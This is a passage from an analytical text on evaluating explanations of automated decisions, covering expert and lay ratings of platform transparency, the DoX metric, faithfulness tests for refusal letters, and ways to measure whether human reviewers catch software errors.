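| Google | 52 | 1,680 | 87,300 | 6 hours |

A platform with 87,000 words of documentation has many more chances to satisfy a checklist item than one with 500, because the relevant sentence only has to appear somewhere in the text. But a hotel owner who has half an hour to read may be better off with the shorter text.

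### Experts and lay readers

The three experts and 134 lay participants from the online panel Prolific rated how clearly platforms explained their ranking mechanisms. These are the average ratings for two of the platforms:

| | Tripadvisor | Booking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts | 4.66 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Lay readers | 3.81 | 3.56 | 0.25 |

Both groups rated Tripadvisor above Booking, but this is weak evidence of agreement, since two groups rating at random would put two platforms in the same order half the time. The gap between the platforms' scores is much more informative, and among lay readers there is almost none. If a regulator set the pass mark at 3, Booking would pass comfortably on the lay readers' ratings but fail on the experts'.

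One explanation is that many participants hardly read the documents. Only 55 of the 134 spent more than five minutes reading, although an average Tripadvisor document takes about seven. People who skim a text often choose a safe rating near the middle, which brings the two averages closer together.

A rough calculation suggests that skimming is not the whole explanation. Suppose the 79 quicker participants gave both platforms the same average rating, so that the entire 0.25 difference came from the 55 slower ones. The slower readers make up 41% of the sample, so their ratings would have to differ by 0.25 / 0.41, or about 0.6, which is still only about a quarter of the experts' 2.33. This assumes that slower readers were spread evenly across the platforms. Readers can check this in the survey data that Sovrano and colleagues published. If the slower readers' ratings differ by much more than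 0.6, the quicker readers must have favored the other platform.

The two groups may have been judging different things, which could explain the rest of the gap. A lawyer who knows what Article 5 requires will notice that a page never explains why one factor outweighs another. A lay reader may find the same page clear because it is easy to follow and she doesn't know what is missing. The lay participants were also not necessarily from the businesses that the regulation protects. EU law imposes similar ranking duties towards consumers, and Nolteernsting (2025), in *The European Regulatory Framework of Ranking Transparency on Platform Markets*, argues that these parallel rules leave the scope of the required information unclear. A checklist author therefore has to decide whose understanding to measure before choosing the raters.

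The experts' averages are also sensitive to individual ratings. They are consistent with three whole-number ratings adding up to 14 and 7, so if one expert had rated Booking a point higher, its average would have risen by 0.33, more than the difference between the platforms among lay readers.

### Reading the effect sizes

The study also gives four effect sizes for differences in ratings: 0.42, 0.44, 0.60 and 0.49. Many readers will take these for Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so all four differences would then be fairly substantial.

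They are more likely to be probabilities of superiority. This statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen rating from one group is higher than a randomly chosen rating from the other, and here 0.5 means no difference. If ratings in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the two statistics are related by

PS = Φ(d / √2)

where PS is the probability of superiority and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula allows a check, because the published averages and standard deviations give a separate estimate of d. Ignoring which group scored higher, the results are:

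| Published effect size | d, if the published figure is a probability of superiority | d from the averages and standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.29 | about 0.3 |
| 0.44 | 0.21 | about 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | about 0.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.04 | about 0.03 |

The two columns match closely in all four rows, so this reading of the published figures is very likely right. It is not certain, because it relies on rounded figures and ratings on a short scale are never exactly normally distributed. Recomputing the statistic from the individual ratings would show whether it is right.

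The mistake would matter most for the last row. A probability of superiority of 0.49 means that the two groups gave practically the same ratings, whereas a standardised difference of 0.49 is close to a medium effect and would be the second largest of the four. Researchers can prevent this by naming the statistic and stating which value means "no difference".

### How the DoX metric scores a text

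Sovrano and colleagues tested two kinds of software: ChatGPT (versions 3.5 and 4), to which they put the checklist, and DoXpert. DoXpert builds on a metric called Degree of Explainability (DoX), which Sovrano and Vitali (2021) proposed in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*. They start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that explaining something means answering questions about it in order to produce understanding. On this view, a text has more explaining power if it answers more of the basic questions a reader might ask, such as why, how, when and what for.

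To calculate DoX, someone first lists the aspects that need explaining. For the benefits agency's refusal letter, these might be "income", "payday" and "claim". The software combines each aspect with each basic question to produce questions such as "Why income?" and "When payday?". It then breaks the letter into short clauses and uses a language model to turn every clause and question into a list of numbers. The closer a clause's numbers are to a question's, the higher the software scores the clause's relevance as an answer. It drops near-duplicate clauses and adds up the relevance scores of the rest.

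Let P(q, a) be that sum for question type q and aspect a. The score for one question type is its average over all the aspects in the list A:

R(q) = Σₐ P(q, a) / |A|

DoX is the full set of these scores, one for each question type. Averaging them gives a single number, the average DoX.

Sovrano and Vitali illustrate this with a list of aspects of heart disease. The sentence "angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen" has an average DoX of 0.29. It scores 0.59 for "what effect" and 0.57 for "why" and "how", but zero for "who" and "when". A sentence about being happy that a journal has accepted an article scores zero for every question, because it mentions none of the listed aspects.

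The separate scores are probably more useful to the agency than the average. If the letter scored well on "why" but zero on "when", the agency could add the two pay dates the cleaner needs. The average weights every question equally. Sovrano and Vitali call this naive but defend it as probably the only objective choice, since people disagree about which questions matter most. But equal weighting is also a choice, and for the cleaner, "when" matters far more than "who".

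DoX is objective in the sense that the same text, settings and language model always produce the same score. Unlike a satisfaction survey, it can therefore detect unanswered questions in a text that readers are happy with. In experiments on healthcare and finance systems with more than 190 participants, Sovrano and Vitali found statistically significant support for the metric, but their results don't show that it can replace comprehension questions.

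DoX also does not measure whether a text is true. If the agency's letter wrongly told the cleaner that the software counts income by calendar month, it would score about as well as an accurate letter, because both answer the same questions. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that good explanations can turn out to be false. Another problem is that long texts tend to score higher than short ones, even if few people would finish them, because the formula adds up relevant clauses.

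### A baseline that always answers "no"

The best program agreed with the experts on 63.89% of the checklist items. The study's baseline, a dummy scorer that answers "yes" to everything, agreed on 39.81%, so the software appears to have added about 24 percentage points.

But the experts must then have answered "yes" to only 39.81% of the items. If every item had a yes or no answer, a dummy that always answered "no" would have agreed with them on the other 60.19%, so the real gain is less than four points. (The experts' frequent "no" fits the European Commission's view, which Nolteernsting mentions, that platforms still provide too little information.)

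Both published percentages are consistent with a total of 108 answers. With that total, the software got 69 right, and a baseline that always answers "no" would have got 65. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the software's accuracy runs from about 55% to 73%, which easily includes the baseline's result. If the software answered "yes" as often as the experts did, its kappa would be about 0.25, far below the level human coders usually aim for.

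Sovrano and colleagues describe their tools as showing "promising results as reliable proxies for compliance assessments", but the overall agreement figure does not support the word "reliable". The software could still have been useful. If it scored higher than a dummy that always answers "no", it must have found some passages that satisfy the law, which the dummy never does. To judge its usefulness, a regulator would need to know how many of the experts' "yes" answers the software found and how often it wrongly answered "yes".

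Marino and colleagues' results on fictional documents suggest that newer models may well do better. The choice of baseline matters just as much for these models, especially because an incorrect early assessment can carry over into later documentation, safeguards and deployment decisions, as *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) warns.

### Official accounts and applicants' accounts of a visa system

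Researchers can also compare accounts that contain no ratings. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares official documents about a Canadian visa system with online discussions among applicants. The immigration department uses the system to sort overseas applications for temporary resident visas by complexity and to automatically find some applicants eligible. The two official documents are the department's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and a peer review by the National Research Council.

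The researchers coded both documents under the headings of bureaucratic processes, human discretion and the algorithm. For the applicants' side, they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. A program grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers kept the three specifically about temporary visas. They analysed the posts in these topics by hand, roughly 160 posts or about 5% of the total.

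According to the AIA, the software never refuses anyone, and officers make every final decision. The department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", and reported that the algorithm is not difficult to interpret. The peer reviewers praised the decision tree model for its transparency. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. However, only nine of the AIA's 65 risk questions ask for a longer written answer, and much of the supporting material, such as records of bias testing, is not public.

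The applicants described something very different. One post concerned a traveller who needed a visa for a four-hour layover and had reported having C$1,500 for it. According to the refusal letter, his assets were insufficient for his purpose of travel, but the passage in the post didn't state how much he needed. Other applicants asked whether holding an American visa would speed up their applications, or compared waiting times to work out when they might hear back. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November and worried that another refusal would harm their future chances.

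Das and colleagues describe three asymmetries between these accounts. Officials can inspect the system's logic, while applicants have to infer it from one another's cases. Officials say the rules are uniform, while applicants suspect that their nationality and place of application affect how the system treats them. Officials treat the effects of a decision as reversible, but an applicant who reapplies successfully may still miss the birth or wedding she wanted to attend.

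The posts are good evidence that some applicants could not work out why they had been refused, but they cannot show how common this is. People with puzzling refusals have more reason to post than people who quickly got a visa, and the data lacked posts that users or moderators had deleted. The researchers treat the discussions as situated accounts, not representative opinion. The posts also cannot establish whether nationality matters, as some applicants suspect, because that would require comparing outcomes and waiting times for similar applications from different countries.

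Both accounts can also be true, because they partly concern different things. The AIA and the peer review describe a sorting model, whereas the layover passenger was trying to understand an officer's refusal. The model could be easy to interpret even if the letter was useless to him. Explaining a system is different from explaining a decision, and an assessor who read only the AIA would have no reason to look at the letters.

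According to the AIA, officers do not see the software's rules or any results of its analysis, which should protect their judgement from its influence. The comparison should examine this official safeguard more closely, because it could also make it harder for officers to notice a faulty rule. Assessors would probably score the arrangement higher if they valued independence than if they valued officers' ability to detect the system's errors.

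### What agreement and disagreement can mean

When two methods disagree, it is better for an assessor to find out why than to trust the more expert one or split the difference, because the reason determines what to do next.

**One measure may be wrong.** If lay readers skim, for example, their ratings become noisier whatever the researchers want to measure. An assessor can check for such an error by improving the suspect measure and seeing whether the gap shrinks. For the platform ratings, new participants could be given a shorter extract and asked a few questions that only someone who had read it could answer. Expert ratings need checking too, and a fourth lawyer could rate Booking without seeing the other three ratings.

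**The methods may measure different constructs.** If so, better data will not close the gap between their ratings and may widen it. Suppose a lawyer gives the agency's refusal letter 5 out of 5 because it contains everything the law requires, while claimants give it an average of 2 because they can't find the disputed £2,000 in four pages of legal text. Neither is mistaken, so the regulator should report the two ratings under separate names. It can test this explanation by asking the lawyer to rate how easily a claimant could find the figure. If his rating drops to about 2, the two groups were answering different questions.

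**Raters may agree because they share a bias.** Suppose the lawyer, the claimants and a rating program all rate the letter highly, but it says the decision software counts a calendar month when it counts a rolling one. None of them has seen how the software works, so they all miss the error. Two raters could also agree because both give higher ratings to long or confidently worded letters. An assessor can test for this by changing one feature at a time, such as adding a page of irrelevant but well-written text to some copies of the letter and checking whether the ratings rise.

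Agreement is therefore most convincing when the methods are likely to fail in different ways. If the lawyer and the claimants both consider the letter clear, they could easily be making the same mistake. A shared mistake is much less likely if a log of the income calculation also matches the letter, because the log does not depend on anyone's impression of the text.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. In the platform study, part of the gap between experts and lay readers probably came from skimming, and much of the rest probably came from the two groups rating different constructs. An assessor who lacks the time to separate these causes should at least publish both sets of ratings, the reading times and the question each group answered.

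## Testing whether an explanation is accurate, specific and usable

Ratings alone cannot show whether a refusal letter is accurate, specific and usable. An assessor also has to compare the letter with the software, other people's letters, what recipients manage to do with it, and the record of how the caseworker handled the claim. Accuracy comes first because a letter that gives the wrong reason does more harm if it is also detailed and easy to act on. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, argue that invented reasons can be worse than no explanation.

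### Accuracy

Suppose the benefits agency's letter gives the cleaner two reasons: her earnings did not match her employer's records, and she had recently changed address. The assessor copies her record into a test version of the software, changes one item at a time and reruns the software after each change. The software flags any score above 50.

| Change to the cleaner's record | Score | Flagged? |
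|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | Yes |
| Old address restored | 70 | Yes |
| Second payday moved from 29 April to 30 April | 31 | No |

The first reason is accurate, but the second is close to false because the new address adds only two points. The last row also shows that a one-day difference in her payday changes the outcome of the claim, which the letter left out.

The assessor moved the payday instead of overwriting the £2,000 with £1,000 to keep the record consistent. Overwriting the figure would have left two payments in the window but only one month's income. Such a record might never occur in practice, and a model can produce odd outputs for inputs unlike its training data.

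For evidence, the assessor needs the software version that ran on the day, the record as it stood then, and a log of the reruns. If the agency has not kept the old version, nobody can check the letter, and that should count against the agency. If the software gives varying answers to the same input, the assessor needs to run it several times for each change.

A letter passes if correcting each factor it names moves the score as the letter implies, and if no factor it leaves out matters more than those it names. The assessor should test a random sample of letters. Even if 60 letters all pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 5%.

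### Plausible reasons that the model never used

Many failures come from how the agency obtains its reasons. Winikoff and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. One comes directly from the software that made the decision, or from a log of what it did. The other is post-hoc, meaning that a separate proxy model constructs the reasons after the decision.

Suppose the agency's model is too complex to read, so the supplier trains a simpler model to imitate it and takes the reasons from the simpler one. If the original uses irregular pay dates to flag people, and many cleaning firms pay on irregular dates, the simpler model may learn that working in cleaning predicts a flag. It could reproduce 95% of the original model's flags and still give a reason that the original never uses. "People in your occupation often misreport earnings" would sound plausible to a caseworker, but changing the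 occupation in the record would not change the original model's score.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning and become less reliable as models get more complex. He concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only when the model is simple enough to interpret. That conclusion is too strong for single decisions. However complex the model is, a rerun can confirm that the software would not have flagged the cleaner if the payday had been 30 April. Confirming a general account of how the model works would take reruns on many different claims.

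Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's behavior for a particular input. Unfortunately, they test this in different ways, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the tests are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

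sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

where s(x) is the score for record x and R is the set of factors that the explanation names. An explanation does well if its comprehensiveness is high, because removing the named factors then changes the score a lot. It also does well if its sufficiency figure is low, because the named factors then produce most of the score on their own. In a credit record, "removing" a factor can mean replacing it with an approved applicant's value.

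Shanklin and colleagues describe a borrower whose record has four problems. Missed payments add 3 to the risk score and recent credit applications add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4, but only when both are present. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing reasons with a version of Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the factors that produce it. This method assigns 2 to each of the last two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications.

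But if the figure for credit use was a mistake, correcting it would cut the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor would. The notice gives the borrower no reason to check it. Applying the two formulas to this notice and to one that names credit use gives:

| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and recent applications | 5.5 | 4 |
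| Missed payments and heavy credit use | 7 | 6.5 |

Each test gives a different notice the better score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is simply correct, because an explanation can only be accurate about a definite claim, and a bare list of reasons doesn't specify one. The assessor should therefore write down the claim before running either test. For a letter meant to help people find mistakes, "correcting this factor would have helped you most" is a sensible claim, but it does not work in every case. When two problems are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so a test that changes one factor at a time will miss both. Changing factors in pairs as well will catch them.

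The assessor also has to decide what value to change each factor to. If a refused applicant is compared with an outstanding one, almost every factor looks like a reason for the refusal. The official interpretation of Regulation B, the American rule on credit refusal notices, gives comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one possible method. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor, though the method also allows a closer comparison. Shanklin and colleagues prefer the closer comparison because it shows the applicant where she fell short of approval.

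### Simplicity and trade secrets

A short explanation of a complex model can be completely true if it claims little, even though an exact account of the model would be unreadable. For example, "We would not have flagged your claim if your second payday had been a day later" is true, but shortening it to "You earn too much" would make it false. Winikoff and colleagues suggest that an explanation can also state its scope, for instance that salary decided a loan application as long as certain other factors stay within a range. The assessor should test the sentence that the claimant received, because someone can introduce errors when shortening the technical output.

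A supplier may refuse to allow any reruns, arguing that they would expose trade secrets. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, surveyed data protection authorities in 30 European countries. Of the 21 that replied, 10 said that organisations invoke trade secrets or intellectual property when people complain about access to their data, though Custers and Heijne did not ask how often. The French authority noted that some organisations do this without explaining how disclosure would harm them, and it requires them to give reasons.

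Secrecy is a reason to choose carefully who sees the disputed information, but the letter should still be tested. A regulator or court can see the information, as under *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, or an auditor can rerun the software on the supplier's premises under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes telling people how the facts would have had to differ for a different result, without disclosing the formula.

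The agency must still give the cleaner her own pay dates, which are not the supplier's secret. A court that sees the formula can establish whether her letter is true, but that will not help her decide whether to appeal.

### Specificity

An accurate letter can still be so general that it would suit almost anybody. To test for this, the assessor takes a random sample of letters, removes names and case numbers, and checks whether recipients could exchange reasons without anyone noticing. Suppose 200 of the agency's refusal letters contain only six distinct reason texts:

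| Reason text | Letters |
|---|---|
| "Your earnings do not match our records." | 118 |
| "Your income was above the limit." | 46 |
| "You did not declare an employer." | 17 |
| "You did not send the payslips we asked for by the deadline." | 11 |
| "We could not confirm your employment." | 5 |
| "You already have an open claim." | 3 |

Two letters picked at random would have the same text about 41% of the time. Some people are refused for the same reason, so this figure alone doesn't show that the letters are inadequate. The assessor has to read the case files of people who received each text.

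Suppose she reads 20 of the 118 files for the first text. Eight involve two paydays in one month, five a typing error by the employer, four an undeclared second job and three a late payment from an earlier month. The cleaner needs to send payslips that show her pay dates, while someone with a typing error needs a correction from the employer. People with an undeclared job may have nothing to contest. The text fails because all of them receive the same sentence and have to guess which group they are in.

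The text about missing payslips is much better. All 11 recipients can answer it the same way, by showing that they sent the payslips in time or had a good reason for the delay. It only needs to add which payslips the agency wanted and by when. A standard reason is adequate if the same kind of evidence would overturn every refusal that uses it, and if the letter fills in any details that vary. The text about an open claim is probably adequate too, as long as it identifies the other claim.

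Counting distinct texts can also make letters look more specific than they are. A language model could write the sentence about earnings in 118 different ways, which would raise the count from 6 to 123 without adding any facts. A matching exercise would detect this. The assessor picks two cases from the group with mismatched earnings, gives someone both case files and both letters, and asks which letter goes with which file. Guessing gets half the pairs right on average, so a result of 23 out of 40 would suggest that the letters contain little about the individual cases.

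American lenders have long used standard reasons for denying credit. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), Regulation B requires "specific" reasons and suggests phrases such as "length of employment" and "limited credit experience". Lenders don't have to explain how a factor affected the application, so a notice can be lawful even if it doesn't state how many credit enquiries are too many.

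For a time, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, asked lenders for more detail when they picked reasons from the regulation's sample forms (*Circular 2023-03*, 2023). A law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), explains that "purchasing history" would have been too vague. The lender would have had to add details such as the type of shop or the goods purchased.

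The CFPB withdrew this circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms, effective 12 May 2025, but described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" (Federal Register, 2025). Regulation B still applies. Shanklin and colleagues report that a 2026 rule removed its "effects test", which concerned lending practices with discriminatory effects, but kept the notice requirements. An assessor should therefore score notices against the regulation and its official interpretation, and treat the circular's examples as good practice at most.

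Agencies may also object that specific letters teach people to cheat. If a letter mentions pay dates, a claimant might ask her employer to pay her a day later. But her income would be the same, so if the later date changes the result, the software is at fault. The objection is more convincing for fraud checks. If letters revealed that the software ignores differences below £50, some people would under-declare their earnings by £49. The agency can leave that threshold out of the letter, tell each claimant which of her own figures it disputes, and let an auditor check how the software applies the threshold. To prevent agencies from using this objection to withhold everything, they should have to identify each sentence they want to leave out and explain how a dishonest claimant could use it.

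### Usability

A usability test measures whether people can use an explanation to find an error, supply missing evidence, or decide sensibly whether to appeal. Satisfaction scales and comprehension questions don't measure this. Custers and Heijne similarly propose that information provided in response to an access request is useful if it helps people exercise their rights.

Suppose the assessor recruits 400 past claimants and gives each of them a fictional claimant's refusal letter, payslips and bank statement. Half get the agency's current letter, and half get a revised one that states both pay dates. Within each group, half the refusals rest on a mistake and half are correct. Participants circle any figure they think is wrong, choose which documents to send, and say whether they would appeal. The correct refusals are necessary because a letter that made everybody appeal would otherwise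 look excellent. These are invented results for the last question:

| | Would appeal a wrong refusal | Would appeal a correct refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Current letter | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Revised letter | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

With the current letter, most people would appeal whether or not their refusal was correct. The 10-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 23, so the letter may not help them decide at all. The revised letter mostly benefits people who were correctly refused, because it saves them a pointless appeal.

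The agency should set the pass condition before the test. It might require that at least 75% of people with a wrong refusal circle the right figure, and that they are at least 40 percentage points more likely to appeal than people with a correct refusal. A typical failure is a letter written in plain English that contains nothing a claimant could check.

Many people never receive enough information to use. In its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), the privacy group noyb analysed 121 requests for personal data connected with its own legal cases since 2018. Of these, 16.5% got a satisfactory reply, 53.7% an incomplete one and almost 30% none. These figures do not show how often explanations of decisions fail, because the requests were about personal data in general and a group that sues companies tends to deal with the worst of them. But Bowyer et al. (2022) also found that non-compliance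 and poor-quality responses hampered people who requested their own data.

In Custers and Heijne's survey, only 3 of the 10 authorities that answered the question said that organisations describe how their algorithms work when people ask, although 11 of 16 considered such a description essential. The survey dates from 2020 and 2021, before the EU Court of Justice clarified the duty to explain. It also relied on the authorities' impressions, which come largely from disputes.

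American borrowers get reasons for a credit refusal without having to ask, but may not be able to use them. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* notes that refusal notices should help people improve their credit or fix errors, but that some analysts consider the notices rarely actionable. This may be partly because of their format. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes notices that give at most four reasons and are less precise than a counterfactual explanation.

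*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) includes sample explanations that differ in precision. In one, a successful applicant learns that more than six credit enquiries in six months would have led to a refusal, and that applying for new loans could have increased the number. Another gives the same limit but refers only to "activities requiring a credit inquiry". A borrower who doesn't know what counts as an enquiry could act only on the first.

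### Completeness

So far, the tests have treated the software's flag as if it were the decision, but the agency refused the cleaner's claim only after a caseworker confirmed the flag. Article 86 of the AI Act likewise requires more than an account of the flag. To test completeness, the assessor reconstructs the steps from the logs and case notes and compares them with the letter:

| What happened | What the letter says | Problem |
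|---|---|---|
| Software compared two sets of records and flagged the claim | "We checked your claim against our records." | Hides the software |
| The caseworker confirmed the flag after eleven seconds and opened no payslips | "A trained caseworker carefully considered your claim." | Overstates the review |
| Nobody contacted the employer | Nothing | The cleaner may assume that somebody did |

The letter passes if the records confirm each statement and a reader can tell what the software contributed, what the caseworker checked and whether he could have decided otherwise. An honest letter might read, "Software flagged your claim because it counted two payments in one month. A caseworker confirmed the refusal without opening your payslips." Few agencies would want to send this, but it would tell the cleaner what to put in her appeal.

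Custers and Heijne mention a Spanish case in which a man who had been refused a credit card asked a CaixaBank company for his data and complained that the answer was incomplete. Spain's data protection authority agreed that the company had not told him about the automated system or its logic, and ordered it to give a complete answer.

A letter can also report the software's reasons accurately but misstate why the claim was refused. Suppose a caseworker realises that the two paydays explain a mismatch in earnings, but refuses the claim because he finds an undeclared second job. If the letter template automatically prints the software's reasons, the letter will pass the rerun test even though the caseworker rejected those reasons. Shanklin and colleagues set human intervention aside, so the faithfulness tests they compare would not detect this error either. The assessor has to compare the caseworkers'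 notes with the letters.

A caseworker's notes are weaker evidence than a rerun of the system, because nobody can change one fact and repeat his decision with everything else the same. He may also have thought of his reasons after deciding, so the agency should require him to write them down before he confirms the flag. If the agency is worried about his safety or privacy, it can leave his name out of the letter and disclose it only to the appeal body.

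## Testing whether human review changes wrong decisions

The cleaner can learn from an honest letter that a caseworker confirmed her refusal, but not whether his review could have prevented a mistake. Review protects claimants only if it corrects more decisions than it makes wrong. To measure that, an assessor has to know which decisions were wrong, which the agency's logs don't record. But the logs are easy to examine, and they can reveal when nobody is really reviewing the decisions.

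### What logs can show

The simplest log indicator is the override rate. A rate of zero over several thousand flags is worth investigating, since the software is unlikely to have been right every time. Most systems can log more than this:

| Indicator | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Whether a longer review was careful, or the caseworker was away from his desk |
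| Records opened | Flags confirmed without a look at the payslips | Whether he read what he opened |
| Reasons recorded | The same sentence pasted into hundreds of cases | Whether he thought of the reason before or after deciding |
| Override rate of each reviewer | How far a claimant's result depends on who gets her file | Which reviewer is right |

Average review times can mislead because a few long reviews can hide many short ones. If the caseworker spends eleven seconds on each of 80 flags and half an hour on each of the other ten, his average is a seemingly reasonable three and a half minutes. The assessor should therefore look at the whole distribution. She can time how long it takes to open a payslip and find both pay dates, say 40 seconds, and count the reviews that were shorter.

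Comparing reviewers works best if the agency assigns flags to them at random. Suppose two caseworkers each get 1,000 flags this way, and one rejects 10 while the other rejects 60. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, so whether a claimant gets her money depends partly on who reviews her file. If the agency instead gives the hardest claims to its most experienced caseworker, the same gap might be entirely appropriate.

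### Which cases reach a reviewer

The agency's caseworkers see every claim that the software flags but none of the others, so they can prevent wrong refusals but not wrong payments. Other organisations send reviewers only the software's low-confidence outputs, an arrangement described in British government guidance, so reviewers cannot correct errors in the rest.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows that technical settings can greatly change how many outputs a confidence rule sends to human review. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the prompt and output format. Agreement with human coders ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a hypothetical rule sending every output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the version.

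The published percentages also allow a rough count of the errors that a reviewer would have seen, if the human coders' label counts as the right answer:

| | Default version | Version that reasons step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs sent for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Errors among all 1,200 outputs | about 365 | about 378 |
| Errors sent for review | about 239 | about 6 |

Even a perfect reviewer could have corrected only about 65% of the errors in the default version, and less than 2% in the second. Yorke warns that the procedure may have taken the second version's confidence score from a point before the final answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an organisation could make the same mistake without noticing. The experiment involved no reviewers, and a parliamentary question can reasonably fit two topics, so these figures illustrate the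 problem but can't be used to estimate its size in decisions about people.

Sending people only the cases on which the eight versions disagreed would also have missed just over half of the default version's errors. Those errors were the 191 questions on which all eight versions gave the same label but the human coders had chosen a different one.

An assessor should therefore multiply the share of errors that reach a reviewer by the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. If 65% of errors reach the reviewer, who corrects 60% of them, review corrects 39% of all errors, although a report on the reviewed cases alone would give 60%.

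### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose the agency's software issues 10,000 flags, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 218 flags, 120 of them wrong and 98 correct. Reviewer B rejects the same number at random without opening the files. Since 2% of all flags are wrong, only about 4 of B's rejections will be right.

| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 2.18% | 2.18% |
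| Wrong flags rejected | 0 | 120 | about 4 |
| Correct flags rejected | 0 | 98 | about 214 |
| Wrong decisions left | 200 | 178 | about 409 |

The last row is the original number of errors, minus those the reviewer corrects, plus those he introduces. For A, this is 200 − 120 + 98 = 178. Review therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions only if more than half of the overrides are right. For A, 55% are right, just above that threshold. With B, the agency makes about twice as many wrong decisions as it would with no reviewer.

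Detection rate and false-change rate describe a reviewer much better than the override rate does. Reviewer A changed 120 of the 200 wrong flags, a detection rate of 60%, and 98 of the 9,800 correct flags, a false-change rate of 1%. Even at 1%, his false changes offset most of his corrections, because correct flags far outnumber wrong ones.

The two kinds of error are not equally harmful, so the net gain of 22 decisions from reviewing 10,000 flags can understate the value of A's review. His 98 mistakes result in payments to people who don't qualify, while his 120 corrections prevent people from losing income they are owed. If the agency counts a wrong refusal as three times as bad as a wrong payment, A cuts the total harm from 600 to 338, and B raises it to about 801.

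Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, criticises guidance that treats too much agreement with the software as a sign that nobody is really reviewing. Such guidance gives organisations a reason to produce overrides, and overrides like B's are the easiest to produce. Real overrides can also lean in one direction. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An assessor should therefore break overrides down by direction and by group.

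### Seeded errors

Calculating a detection rate requires known errors, and the most direct way to get them is to plant them. A tester creates fictional claims with a known fault, such as two paydays in one month, flags them, and puts them in the caseworkers' ordinary queue. The tester then records which flags the caseworkers reject and intercepts any refusal before it goes out.

The number of seeded errors depends on how precise the result has to be:

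n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected detection rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For a detection rate of 60% and a margin of error of ten percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1², or about 93. With a margin of five points, n rises to 369.

The formula treats the results as independent, but they won't be if each caseworker gets several errors. Suppose 31 caseworkers get three each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The tester then needs 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4 times as many errors, or about 131. Three errors per person are also far too few to judge individuals. A caseworker who normally catches 60% of errors will miss all three about 6% of the time, so among 31 such caseworkers, two would probably seem unable to catch errors just by chance.

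The tester should spread the seeded errors out. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A queue full of seeded errors would therefore make caseworkers look more vigilant than they normally are. At one seeded error per 100 flags, 93 errors require 9,300 flags, which 20 caseworkers with a target of 90 a day each would review in just over five days.

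*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and people who had come to rely on them then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. Reviewers tested in the software's first week could therefore catch many more errors than they would six months later. Spatola recommends testing whether people can detect failures after repeated exposure.

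A detection rate covers only the types of error that the tester included. If she copies errors from successful appeals, she will leave out mistakes that claimants don't notice. She should report each type separately, because caseworkers may catch 90% of typing errors but only 20% of double paydays. Seeded errors also don't measure how often caseworkers change correct decisions, so the test needs some fictional claims with correct flags as well.

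The main ethical requirement is that no real person loses money or waits much longer for it. At five minutes each, 93 fictional claims take nearly eight hours of caseworkers' time, which is tolerable in a benefits office. In child protection or domestic violence, a fictional emergency could draw staff away from a real one, so the test should run in a training system. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when, and managers shouldn't use the results to discipline individuals. Otherwise, caseworkers may start rejecting anything that looks like a test.

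### Deciding before seeing the output

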